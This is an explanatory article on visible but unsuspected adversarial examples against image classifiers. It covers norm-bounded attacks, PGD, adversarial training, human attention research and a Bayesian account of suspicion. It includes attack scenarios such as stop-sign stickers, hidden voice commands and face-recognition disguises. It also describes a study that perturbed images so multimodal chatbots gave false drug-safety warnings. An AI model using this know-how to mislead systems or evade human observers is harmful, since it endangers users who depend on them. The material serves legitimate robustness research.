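# Adversarial examples that people can see but do not suspect

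## Adversarial examples and the assumption that they must be invisible

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has built to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known cases are photographs with faint added noise. In one widely reproduced picture, people still see a panda, but an image-recognition network labels it a gibbon. Such cases led many researchers to treat invisibility as part of the definition. But attackers can also make visible changes, such as sticking a printed patch on an object or wearing patterned spectacle frames. These attacks depend on people taking the change for something ordinary or not looking at it.

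### Classifiers, losses and the definition

Most of this research concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, which for a greyscale picture are the brightness values of its pixels. It computes a score for every class, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and outputs the class with the highest probability. If a photograph of a cat gets probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, the classifier labels it "cat". *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes this process formally.

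The loss measures how badly such an output fits the right answer. A common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. Here that is about 0.36, and if the probability for cat fell to 0.1, the loss would rise to 2.30. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to lower the average loss on labelled examples. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the same mathematics to adjust the pixels so that the loss goes up.

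Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, define adversarial examples as inputs "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", wording that already appeared in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017). This definition doesn't limit how large or visible a change can be. Nor does it require the attacker to start from an existing input, so a picture drawn from scratch qualifies, as does a photograph with an obvious sticker in it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, call it a common misunderstanding that adversarial examples are imperceptible by definition. The point mattered to their study because they wanted to know whether such images can mislead people, and changing how a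 person classifies a picture means changing what that person perceives.

Such a broad definition is hard to compute with, because identifying a model's mistakes requires the correct answer for every input an attacker might devise, and usually only a human can supply it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) gives this as the reason researchers settled on a narrower problem. They start from an input whose label they know, permit only small changes, and assume that the label stays the same.

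### The standard attack problem

In symbols, the attacker looks for

$$\delta_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y)$$

where x is the original input, y its correct label and L the loss. The perturbation δ is the change that the attacker adds, and ‖δ‖ is its size under some chosen measure of distance, called a norm. The limit ε is the norm bound. So the attacker wants whichever change hurts the model most, among all changes no larger than ε. In the targeted variant, the attacker pushes the model towards one particular wrong label instead of any wrong label.

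Gilmer and colleagues inferred these rules from well over fifty papers on defences, many of which never stated them outright. Under the rules, the attacker starts from an image drawn at random from the same source as the test data, rather than one they choose.

Three norms dominate, and a very small image is enough to show how they differ. Take four grey pixels with brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), say x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8), and three possible perturbations:

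| Perturbation δ | Altered image x + δ | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 |
| B: (0, 0, +0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| C: (+0.8, 0, 0, 0) | (1.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For A, that is the square root of 4 × 0.01, or 0.2. The ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels that changed, regardless of how much each one changed.

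Which attacks count as small depends on the norm. A bound of 0.1 in ℓ∞ admits only A. A bound of 0.2 in ℓ2 admits A and B, and a bound of one pixel in ℓ0 admits B and C, although C turns a dark pixel pure white. A sticker resembles C on a larger scale, since it changes few pixels but changes each one a lot. Much of the literature has instead studied perturbations like A, which stay within one small norm bound over the whole input and treat every region alike. These can be called "small uniform noise".

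### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

An attacker cannot try every permitted δ, so the maximisation needs a search method. The usual one is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work. Under an ℓ∞ bound it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
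2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel one small step in the harmful direction.
4. If any pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from the second step.

On the four-pixel image, let ε be 0.1 and the step size 0.06, and suppose the harmful directions are up, down, up, down. For simplicity, the attack starts from x itself. One step gives (0.26, 0.44, 0.56, 0.74). A second would give (0.32, 0.38, 0.62, 0.68), where each pixel is 0.12 from its original value, so the projection brings the image back to (0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7), which is perturbation A.

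PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst possible perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, though they allowed that some isolated, more damaging point could exist. Testing a defence with a weak attack makes it look more robust than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later work showed to be less robust than originally reported.

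Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of training images, the developer runs PGD against the model as it currently stands, keeps the original labels, and then adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the attacked versions. The next batch faces a fresh attack on the updated model. Mądry and colleagues write the whole procedure as a minimisation wrapped around the attacker's maximisation:

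$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y) \Big]$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over the data. In 2017 they tried this on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker shift each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A network with ordinary training labelled 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly. With adversarial training the figure was 87.3%, and it was 45.8% when PGD attacked the images. They called that robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". It also covers only perturbations within the bound that the developer chose. A sticker lies outside it.

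### How small perturbations became the rule

Work on small perturbations predates PGD. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" and searched for the smallest change, in ℓ2, that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. On photographs, the changes they needed were too small to see. They argued that a small perturbation cannot turn one kind of object into another, so a network that had really learned the classes should not change its answer. The result was striking because the changes were invisible, which exposed a gap between human and machine vision. Gilmer and colleagues see this paper as one source of the later focus on small perturbations.

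Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a reason for ε in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to a perturbation that is smaller than this at every pixel. Because this condition limits the largest change to any single pixel, it leads naturally to the ℓ∞ norm.

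They also explained why such tiny changes work. Consider a model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts each of n pixels by ε in the direction of its weight, and the weights have average size m, the total moves by ε × m × n. With ε at 0.01 and m at 1, the total moves by only 0.04 for a four-pixel image but by 7.84 for a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, even though the ℓ∞ norm of the change is 0.01 in both cases. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. Their fast gradient sign method is in effect PGD with a single step of size ε. It needed little enough computation to make adversarial training practical.

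The panda photograph used an ε of 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record. For handwritten digits, the same paper used 0.25, a quarter of the way from black to white, which sensor precision cannot justify. The paper's reasons were that each pixel of a digit is essentially ink or no ink, and that people could easily read the altered digits. (At that bound, adversarial training cut one model's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.) So as early as 2014, researchers were justifying ε in two different ways, by what a sensor can register and by what a reader can still recognise.

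Later work mostly kept the formula without distinguishing the two arguments. Mądry and colleagues said that the permitted perturbations should capture "perceptual similarity", chose the ℓ∞ bound for that purpose, and left richer notions of similarity to future research. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the perturbations in recent papers were usually large enough to see, though many papers were still written as if the goal were stealth. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a 2025 survey of attacks on computer vision by Guo, Qian and colleagues, still introduces adversarial attacks as inputs that remain imperceptible to people and describes ε as the way to keep them so, "without raising suspicion". Yet it also covers patches and spectacle frames, which anyone can see.

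### The two purposes of the bound

The first purpose of the norm bound is to keep the correct label unchanged. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a cat with a dog, and the model would be right to answer "dog". Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same flat grey. Adversarial training depends heavily on the label staying correct, because the developer copies the original label onto the attacked image. If the image now shows something else, the model learns a wrong answer.

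Even within bounds that researchers use, a perturbation can change the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes to handwritten digits that would make people read a different digit, such as altering 20 pixels to turn a 3 into a 5. They counted a change as successful if more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new label. Within an ℓ∞ bound of 0.4, 37% of automated attempts and 88% of handmade changes succeeded. They then tested a model that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its answer under any perturbation within that bound for 87% of test digits. The model agreed with people on only 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones, because it kept its answer, as guaranteed, when the correct answer changed. The result concerns large bounds on very simple images, but Tramèr and colleagues expect the same problem with photographs once models can withstand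 comparably strong attacks there.

The second purpose is to represent an attack that nobody sees. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attack code, says that a larger ε is more likely to fool the model but makes the perturbation easier for a human to detect. If someone who spots an attack will stop it, a competent attacker must avoid being noticed. A small ε expresses that requirement only roughly, partly because norms are a poor measure of what people can see. There is also dispute over whether real attackers face this requirement at all.

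One number cannot reliably mark both where a change becomes visible and where it alters the image's true class, because people can notice a change that leaves the class the same. For their experiment on people, Elsayed and colleagues chose an ε of 32 on the 0–255 scale to be large enough for people to notice on a screen, but small enough that a viewer with unlimited time would still name the original class. A bright sticker in the corner of a cat photograph is a plainer example, since people can see the sticker and still call the picture a cat.

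An attack must always leave the correct label unchanged, because if the label changes along with the model's answer, the attacker has not caused an error. The attack needs to be invisible only if somebody who saw the change would act on it, which depends on who is there, what they are doing and what they take the change to be. A limit on pixel values does not account for any of these factors, so it cannot be used to determine whether people would challenge an attack they can see.

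## Seeing a change, attending to it and suspecting it

Suppose that someone puts a sticker on a stop sign so that the camera in a self-driving car misreads it, and that the car has a passenger who could brake. The sticker is in plain view, but the passenger may still do nothing. Four questions bear on what happens:

1. Could a person detect the change if someone asked them to compare the altered sign with the original?
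2. Does the observer notice the change during their real task?
3. Do they look at that part of the scene, or think about it?
4. Do they conclude that something is wrong?

Anyone who compared a stop sign with a sticker on it to one without would see the difference. But a passenger who is reading a message never looks at the sign. Another looks straight at it and reads the word "stop", but could not say afterwards whether it had a sticker on it. A third notices the sticker and assumes bored teenagers put it there. None of them suspects an attack, but for different reasons, and a reminder to watch the road would help only some of them.

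### Detecting a change by comparison

Psychologists study this ability by measuring just noticeable differences. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly sees two patches of grey and picks the brighter one, while the experimenter varies the difference in brightness. Someone who guessed would be right 50% of the time. Experimenters often define the just noticeable difference as the difference at which the person is right 75% of the time. This threshold is therefore partly a convention, and people do somewhat better than chance below it.

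The threshold also depends on viewing conditions. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the eye has high resolution only in about the central five degrees of the visual field, whereas an image classifier receives the whole pixel grid at one resolution. Fine noise in the corner of a picture can therefore reach the model when a person looking at the centre cannot see it, though that person might find it by looking at the corner. To show that a change is imperceptible, researchers have to give observers the best possible conditions, with the original for comparison and plenty of time.

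A change that passes such a test cannot look suspicious, though its effects, such as a car failing to stop, may still arouse suspicion. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, argue that imperceptibility is sufficient but far from necessary for a perturbation to be unsuspicious. Research on attention partly explains why people can see a change without suspecting it.

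### What draws the eye

*Adversarial Attacks on Human Vision* (Mateescu and Bajić, 2022) describes attention as a two-stage process. In the first stage, people effortlessly pick out things that differ from their surroundings in basic features such as colour, orientation or motion, within about 25 to 50 milliseconds. In the second, they slowly and deliberately examine a few places in detail, which can override the initial pull. Salience, the tendency of a region to draw the gaze, mainly concerns the fast stage. Programs often estimate it by comparing each patch of an image with its neighbours, one feature at a time, and combining the differences into a map of where people will probably look.

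Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade published an influential account of these stages, feature integration theory, in 1980. They proposed that the visual system registers simple features everywhere at once, but that a person must attend to a place to bind the features there into an object. People therefore find a red letter among green ones almost immediately, however many green ones there are. Finding a red T among green Ts and red Ls takes longer as the number of letters grows, because no single feature distinguishes the red T from all the others.

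For tampered images, Treisman and Gelade's theory suggests that a fluorescent patch on a plain wall will attract attention, while one that shares the colours and shapes around it may not. Tong and colleagues build on the theory in this way. But the theory explains how people find objects and combine their features, mostly in simple displays, and does not cover how people interpret an odd object once they have found it.

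### Missing what is in plain view

People attending to one thing can fail to notice something unexpected, even when it is striking and fully visible. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the best-known experiment (Simons and Chabris, 1999), participants watched a video of two teams passing a ball and counted the passes of the team in white. Partway through, someone in a gorilla suit walked into the game, pounded her chest and left. About half the participants failed to report the gorilla, even when the experimenters asked in several ways, according to *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022).

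Whether people notice an object depends on their goals as well as its appearance. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which participants tracked black or white shapes on a screen. About 30% missed a red cross, even though nothing else on the screen was red. Participants tracking black shapes noticed an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one, while those tracking white shapes noticed the light grey one more often. A salience map computed from the image alone is therefore not enough to predict what a person busy with a task will notice.

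Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tracked the eyes of 24 radiologists as they searched five sets of chest scans for lung nodules. Each set contained about ten nodules, and the last also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla, and neither did any of 25 people without medical training. More than half of the radiologists who missed it had looked directly at it. Jeremy Wolfe explained in a statement from Brigham and Women's Hospital that they "were looking for cancer nodules, not gorillas". Hults and colleagues have a reservation about the count because the researchers asked each participant three increasingly specific questions and did not specify which answers counted as noticing.

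Radiology researchers also classify missed findings by gaze, as Wolfe (2016) describes in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In a search error, the eyes never land on the target. In a recognition error, they land on it for less than about half a second. In a decision error, the observer examines the target at length and still doesn't report it. Researchers have traditionally thought the three kinds are about equally common. For a tampered sign, the corresponding cases would be a driver who never looked at the sticker, a driver who only glanced at it, and an inspector who studied it and didn't report it. The half-second threshold is only a rule of thumb, because people can rest their eyes on something without registering it.

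*Normal blindness* proposes a mechanism for how a brief glance can miss things. The eyes stay on one spot for about a quarter of a second. Even at the fastest plausible rate, that is enough time to identify at most 8 to 12 items, and a crowded scene can contain more. For each item, the viewer gathers evidence that it is one of the things they are looking for. An unexpected kind of item needs more evidence than a familiar target, and if nothing reaches its threshold in time, the viewer moves on. If this is right, a glance at a stop sign could be long enough to read "stop" but too short to register an odd rectangle beneath the word.

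None of these experiments used tampered signs. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* summarises the nearest evidence, an experiment by Pammer and colleagues. Participants saw pictures of roads as viewed from inside a vehicle, each for 1.5 seconds, and judged whether it was safe to drive there. One in ten did not report a child running towards the road, and over half did not report an adult or child standing close to it. In a simulated traffic stop that Hults and colleagues cite, about 58% of police trainees and a third of experienced officers missed a gun on the dashboard. So people can miss visible things that matter to their task, and a driver could plausibly miss a sticker on a sign.

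The percentages don't apply directly to a sticker on a stop sign, though, because the gorilla was a separate object unrelated to counting passes, whereas the sticker is on something the driver needs to read. The driver is more likely to look in the right place, but can read the sign without noticing the sticker. Trained observers don't always notice more, either. The experienced officers did better than the trainees, but Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. They take this as a sign of expertise, since the analysts had learned to filter out details irrelevant to the match.

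These studies also limit how researchers can test adversarial examples on people. Hults and colleagues insist that the object be entirely unexpected, which usually leaves one usable trial per participant. Once people have seen a gorilla, or answered a question about one, they keep some attention free for the next. A researcher who shows someone fifty pictures and asks which ones an attacker has altered is measuring how well that person finds tampering when searching for it, and the same person might notice far less while driving.

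### Missing rare things despite looking for them

Some observers do search for tampering. A road inspector might check signs for it, or a moderator might check uploaded images. But real attacks would be rare, and Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. Their observers searched pictures somewhat like those that baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

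Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of these misses were mistaken key presses. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food, and gave half of them a key to reverse their previous answer. When the share of pictures with a tool fell from 50% to 2%, misses rose from 10% to 31% among participants without the key. Among those with it, misses rose only from 4% to 10%, which was not a statistically reliable difference. Many people had seen the rare tool, but only after pressing "absent" out of habit. An inspector who can go back to a sign may therefore do better than the 2005 result suggests.

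Haste is unlikely to explain everything, because the effect also appeared in a clinic. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Only about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings also differed in other ways, but they couldn't raise the frequency of cancer in the clinic without revealing the experiment.

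People can miss still rarer targets much more often. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players in a simulated baggage search found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which rarity did not increase misses even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy and people made few errors. These findings apply much more to an inspector who knows what to look for on a tampered sign than to a driver who isn't searching.

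The effect depends partly on how people decide, as well as on how long they search. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that rarity typically reduces both false alarms and correct detections, which suggests that observers demand stronger evidence before they answer "yes". Evans and colleagues saw false alarms fall from 27% to 20% in the clinic, although that difference could be due to chance. They consider such caution sensible in most of life, because someone who glimpses a light in the sky and thinks it is a flying saucer is almost certainly wrong.

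### Suspicion as a probability

The same reasoning gives a workable account of suspicion as the probability of an attack, given what the observer registers. A visible change may raise little suspicion. Suppose a city has 10,001 road signs. Vandals have put harmless stickers on 500, an attacker has put adversarial stickers on one, and the other 9,500 are clean. If an inspector who cannot tell the attacker's stickers from the vandals' comes across a stickered sign, the probability that it is an attack is 1/501, or about 0.2%.

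Suppose that only one harmless sign carries strange coloured noise, perhaps from a printing fault, and that the attacker uses such noise instead of stickers. Two signs then carry the noise and one of them is an attack, so the probability that a sign with the noise is an attack is 1/2. The inspector has 250 times as much reason to suspect the noise as the stickers, even if both are equally visible.

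Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows where the difference comes from. In terms of odds, it reads

$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid s)}{P(\text{harmless} \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(s \mid \text{attack})}{P(s \mid \text{harmless})}$$

where s is what the inspector registers. Before the inspector looks, the odds of an attack are 1 to 10,000. The attacked sign is certain to have a sticker and 5% of harmless signs have one, so seeing a sticker multiplies the odds by 20, to 1 in 500. The noise appears on only one harmless sign in 10,000, so it multiplies the odds by 10,000, which makes them even. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion should therefore choose a change that is common on harmless signs, even if a rarer one would be smaller.

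The probability of an attack also depends on how much the inspector notices. If only nine of the 500 harmless stickered signs have black and white rectangles like the attacker's, an inspector who notices the black and white rectangles should put the probability at 1/10, while one who notices only a sticker should still put it at 1/501. An inspector who overlooks every sticker has no reason to change the original estimate of 1 in 10,001. These frequencies can also change. If attackers put stickers on 100 more clean signs, 101 of the 601 stickered signs would be attacks, or about one in six.

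Whether a given probability of attack justifies a response depends on the stakes. A sticker is worth checking only if missing an attack would be more than 501 times as bad as having to check the sign. For the noise, missing an attack need only be more than twice as bad. One inspector can therefore reasonably ignore a change that another, who guards something more valuable, may need to act on.

The 1/501 is what a well-informed inspector ought to conclude, but real observers don't work from such tables. Someone who has never heard of adversarial stickers won't consider an attack, but may still decide that something is wrong and respond for a different reason. For example, a council worker who peels off a sticker because it is vandalism stops the attack without suspecting one. The probability account helps to predict which changes will go unsuspected, but only tests with people can show whether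 they do.

### Explained away or overlooked

An observer may notice a visible attack but not suspect it because they find an innocent explanation, as attackers hope when they make stickers look like graffiti. Or the observer may overlook it, as attackers hope when they put strong noise in the background of a photograph. The radiologists who missed the gorilla in a lung scan are a clear example of overlooking, because they did not need a harmless explanation for something they had not noticed.

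An attack that depends on being overlooked can look bizarre, but it fails as soon as someone points to it. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe mention that participants who had missed the gorilla in the video were surprised when they saw it afterwards. A graffiti-like sticker can still work after someone points it out, because the person who looks again still sees graffiti. It depends on harmless lookalikes being common. If the city in the example cleaned 490 of the 500 harmless signs and left the attacker's alone, the probability that a stickered sign was an attack would rise from 1/501 to 1/11. The cleaning would not stop an attack that people overlook, unless someone started looking.

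An attack can also rely on some people not noticing a change and others not suspecting it, as with a sticker that most people miss and the rest take for vandalism. An experimenter who records only that nobody reported a problem cannot tell which participants missed the sticker and which saw it but did not suspect an attack. Asking participants first whether they saw anything, and then what they thought it was, would distinguish the two groups.

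### Human attention and a model's reliance on a region

The parts of an image that people look at may differ from the parts a model relies on. Researchers can measure how much a model relies on a region by altering that region and recording how much the output changes, or by computing the gradient there. Mateescu and Bajić use "saliency map" to mean a prediction of where people will look, but machine-learning researchers also use the term for a picture of those gradients, which shows which parts of the image affect the classifier's output.

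The parts of an image that a model relies on can differ widely from the parts people attend to. Elsayed and colleagues removed photographs with large green lawns from their set of cats and dogs, because nearly all of them showed dogs and participants could have used the colour as a shortcut. A classifier trained on such photographs could learn the same shortcut and rely heavily on grass that a person looking at the dog ignores. Altering the grass might then change the classifier's answer without drawing anyone's attention. But models do not necessarily rely on whatever people ignore, so an attacker, or a researcher testing an attack, has to measure both what the model relies on and what people attend to.

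### Stealthy, inconspicuous and natural

Papers on adversarial examples often describe visible attacks in words that don't separate the four questions. A "stealthy" change may be one that nobody can find by comparing it with the original, one that a guard fails to notice, or one that an automated detector misses. "Inconspicuous" properly describes something that doesn't draw attention, but people also use it for things that don't arouse suspicion. These are different properties, since garish spectacles at a costume party draw attention without arousing suspicion.

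"Natural" can mean that a picture looks like an unedited photograph, or that it shows something common. Neither sense implies that viewers will overlook a change to the picture. Mateescu and Bajić review methods that make a chosen region draw more attention, several of which also try to keep the picture looking natural. In one example, the editors rotated one cable in a photograph, and gaze recordings showed that people looked more at that part of the picture.

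Tong and colleagues write that there is "no universal notion" of an unsuspicious adversarial example, and they claim to formalise only one aspect of it. But they describe well-known physical attacks as unsuspicious because people easily ignore them, which treats overlooking a change and explaining it away as the same thing. They then model suspiciousness with DeepGaze II, a program that predicts where people will look. Predicted gaze is a reasonable stand-in for suspicion when the attacker hopes that nobody will look, since people seldom question what they haven't seen. It works poorly for stickers on a stop sign, because drivers should be looking at the sign. If they see the stickers and carry on, the reason must be what they take the stickers to be.

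## Why the threat depends on who is watching

A visible change spoils an attack only if the person who sees it objects and can act in time. People who watch a pirated boxing match online can often see that somebody has tampered with the picture, but they don't mind because the tampering lets them watch for free. A security guard who spots a disguise objects to it and can stop the person wearing it.

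### Five rules for the attacker

Gilmer and colleagues describe attackers by what they are free to submit to the model, and set out five possible rules:

1. Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an input they did not choose, and people must be unable to tell the altered version from it. The panda photograph with faint noise is the standard example.
2. Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker again receives an input, but may change it in any way that keeps its content. A pirate has to show this particular boxing match, but can crop the picture.
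3. Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that looks to a person like a real input. Someone banned from a building can come in any disguise that passes for an ordinary face.
4. Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain kind of content. A spammer needs an image that advertises something, and can draw it from scratch. Malware falls under the same rule, since any program will do as long as it still causes the harm.
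5. Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything. A thief alone with a stolen phone can hold up any object to its face-recognition camera.

Gilmer and colleagues chose the word "indistinguishable" because it stresses the comparison with the original input. An observer who never sees the original cannot make that comparison, so an adversarial example shown to such an observer rarely needs to be fully indistinguishable from it.

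The content-preserving and non-suspicious rules are easy to confuse because both allow visible changes. The content-preserving rule fixes what the input must show, however odd it looks. The non-suspicious rule requires the input to look genuine but lets the attacker choose what it shows. For example, a boxing match filmed off a television screen keeps its content, though anyone can tell it is a pirate copy. A lifelike mask of a stranger looks genuine but preserves nothing of the wearer's face, and a guard who hasn't seen the wearer without the mask has no original to compare it with.

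A defence built for small uniform noise may not help under either rule. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across images of handwritten digits, which left the digits readable. They tested the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence for such digits under the standard rules. Half the time, they needed six tries or fewer to find a line that made the model err, and they didn't need to know how the model worked.

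### What observers want and what they can do

An observer may be an opponent who wants to stop the attack, a collaborator who wants it to succeed, or a neutral third party. There may also be no observer. Gilmer and colleagues treat the boxing viewers as colluding with the attacker. Their example of neutral observers is people who come across an intimate picture that someone has posted on social media to harass the person in it. The attacker needs them to recognise that person, so the picture has to keep its content, but it can look edited.

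Even an observer who opposes the attack matters only if they can prevent or undo the harm. A guard can stop an intruder at the door. If a forged cheque makes a cash machine read too large an amount, a bank teller can later check the photograph of the cheque and reverse the payment. A passenger who realises after a crash that someone altered a road sign can do neither, though the discovery may protect the next car.

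| Scenario | Who sees it | Role | What they can do in time | Attacker's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirated boxing stream | Viewers | Collaborators | Nothing they would want to do | Content-preserving |
| Intimate picture posted to harass | Other users | Neutral | Report it once it is online | Content-preserving |
| Command hidden in a television advert | Resident | Opponent | Cancel the order | Non-suspicious |
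| Banned person at a guarded entrance | Guard | Opponent | Stop them at the door | Non-suspicious |
| Image spam | Recipient | Opponent | Delete it after seeing the advert | Content-constrained |
| Stolen phone, or an entrance with no guard | Nobody | Absent | Nothing | Unconstrained |

An observer can also be a program. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) measures the stealth of attacks in three ways: by asking 127 people how much they thought each picture had been altered, by training a program to detect traces of the attacks in the pictures' frequency patterns, and by counting the requests each attack sent to the target model. These measures can give different results. A picture that no person would question might come from an attack that sent an unusual number of requests, which the service's operator could notice.

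### Streams, speakers, faces and spam

In the boxing case, the pirate has to get past an automated system that compares uploads with the copyrighted broadcast. Real pirates do this with large, obvious changes. Gilmer and colleagues mention cropping and refilming a screen, and cite a report of people hiding films inside 360-degree videos to get past YouTube's checks. Making the changes invisible would matter little to viewers. It also wouldn't protect the stream from an employee of the broadcaster, who would object to any pirated stream of the fight, even one with a clean picture.

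The voice-assistant case is harder to make plausible. An attacker wants a smart speaker to buy something or unlock a security system, and hides the command in a voicemail or an advert. The audio needs to sound innocent only if someone whose suspicion matters is listening and the speaker doesn't confirm the command aloud, since a spoken confirmation would alert the resident anyway. An attacker who doesn't mind the resident finding out has little reason to disguise the command.

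Researchers have built some commands that sound like meaningless noise and others hidden in recordings that are 99% similar to the clean version. According to Gilmer and colleagues, which kind would worry a listener more depends on where the speaker is. A short crackle might mean nothing in a noisy kitchen but alarm someone in a silent bedroom.

In the face-recognition case, a group of banned people wants to get any one member into a restricted area. Cameras compare every face with a list of those banned. Guards don't know all the faces on the list, but they check that faces are uncovered and watch for odd behaviour. The group can choose who goes and what disguise that person wears, as long as the result looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. Without guards, that person could wear anything that kept the cameras from finding a match.

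An entrance that admits only approved people is different, because the attacker has to pass for a particular person. The system might show the guard the photograph it has matched to the visitor. A good enough prosthetic disguise could fool both the system and the guard. Patterned glasses that fool only the system would fail once the guard saw that the photograph showed someone else. If the guard never looks at the photograph, the glasses only have to resemble something a visitor might wear.

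It hardly matters if recipients recognise image spam as spam, since by then they have seen the advert. Whoever runs the filter is a more serious opponent, because they see many messages and can retrain the filter on the ones that got through, so the spammer has to keep producing new ones. Social media companies can also ban an account that tries to upload a forbidden picture, so attackers may not get many attempts. This makes it unrealistic to assume that they can test changes on the system until one works.

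### Suspicion raised by the outcome

Tong and colleagues' claim that an imperceptible change is always unsuspicious holds only when observers see nothing but the input. Even then, observers may object to the picture itself, as they would to an intimate photograph posted without consent. Tong and colleagues themselves say that what matters in security is whether anything people observe is suspicious, and people often see the model's answer as well as the input.

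An invisible attack on a licence plate can fail when a person checks the photograph. Mikhailov and Trusov had suggested that a driver could alter a plate so that a traffic camera misread it. If the camera read another driver's number, that person could contest the ticket, and a reviewer could easily read the real number in the photograph because the change is invisible. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that the misreading would only guarantee human review. Some people pay tickets without checking them, so review isn't certain, but the driver would do better with something that also hid the number from the reviewer, such as fake mud.

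An ordinary-looking input can become suspicious once the observer sees the output. Suppose that one in 10,000 visitors to a building is an impostor with an undetectable disguise, and that the disguise always makes the system display the wrong person's photograph. If the system also makes this mistake with one honest visitor in 1,000, there will be about ten honest mismatches for every impostor. When a guard sees a mismatch, the probability of an attack is then about 1 in 11, up from 1 in 10,000. If the system gets one honest visitor in 20 wrong, that probability is only about 1 in 500. Attacks on an unreliable model are harder to notice because its users come to expect strange answers.

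In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot's answer can reveal an attack. They tested commercial chatbots that accept pictures, changing a picture's pixels so that the chatbot would respond as if it showed something else. In one test, they altered a photograph of Tylenol, a common painkiller, to make the chatbot Grok mistake it for Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. When they asked whether it was safe in pregnancy, Grok warned against it, but its long explanation mentioned Roaccutane by name. A user looking at a box of Tylenol could notice the discrepancy. When the researchers asked for a one-sentence answer, Grok still gave the false warning but did not name Roaccutane.

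They suggest that chatbots should explain their reasoning more fully, partly for this reason. Gilmer and colleagues relay a similar idea for smart speakers, which could notify the owner of every command they receive. Both measures are meant to give an observer who saw nothing wrong with the input a second chance to notice the attack, though neither makes the model harder to fool.

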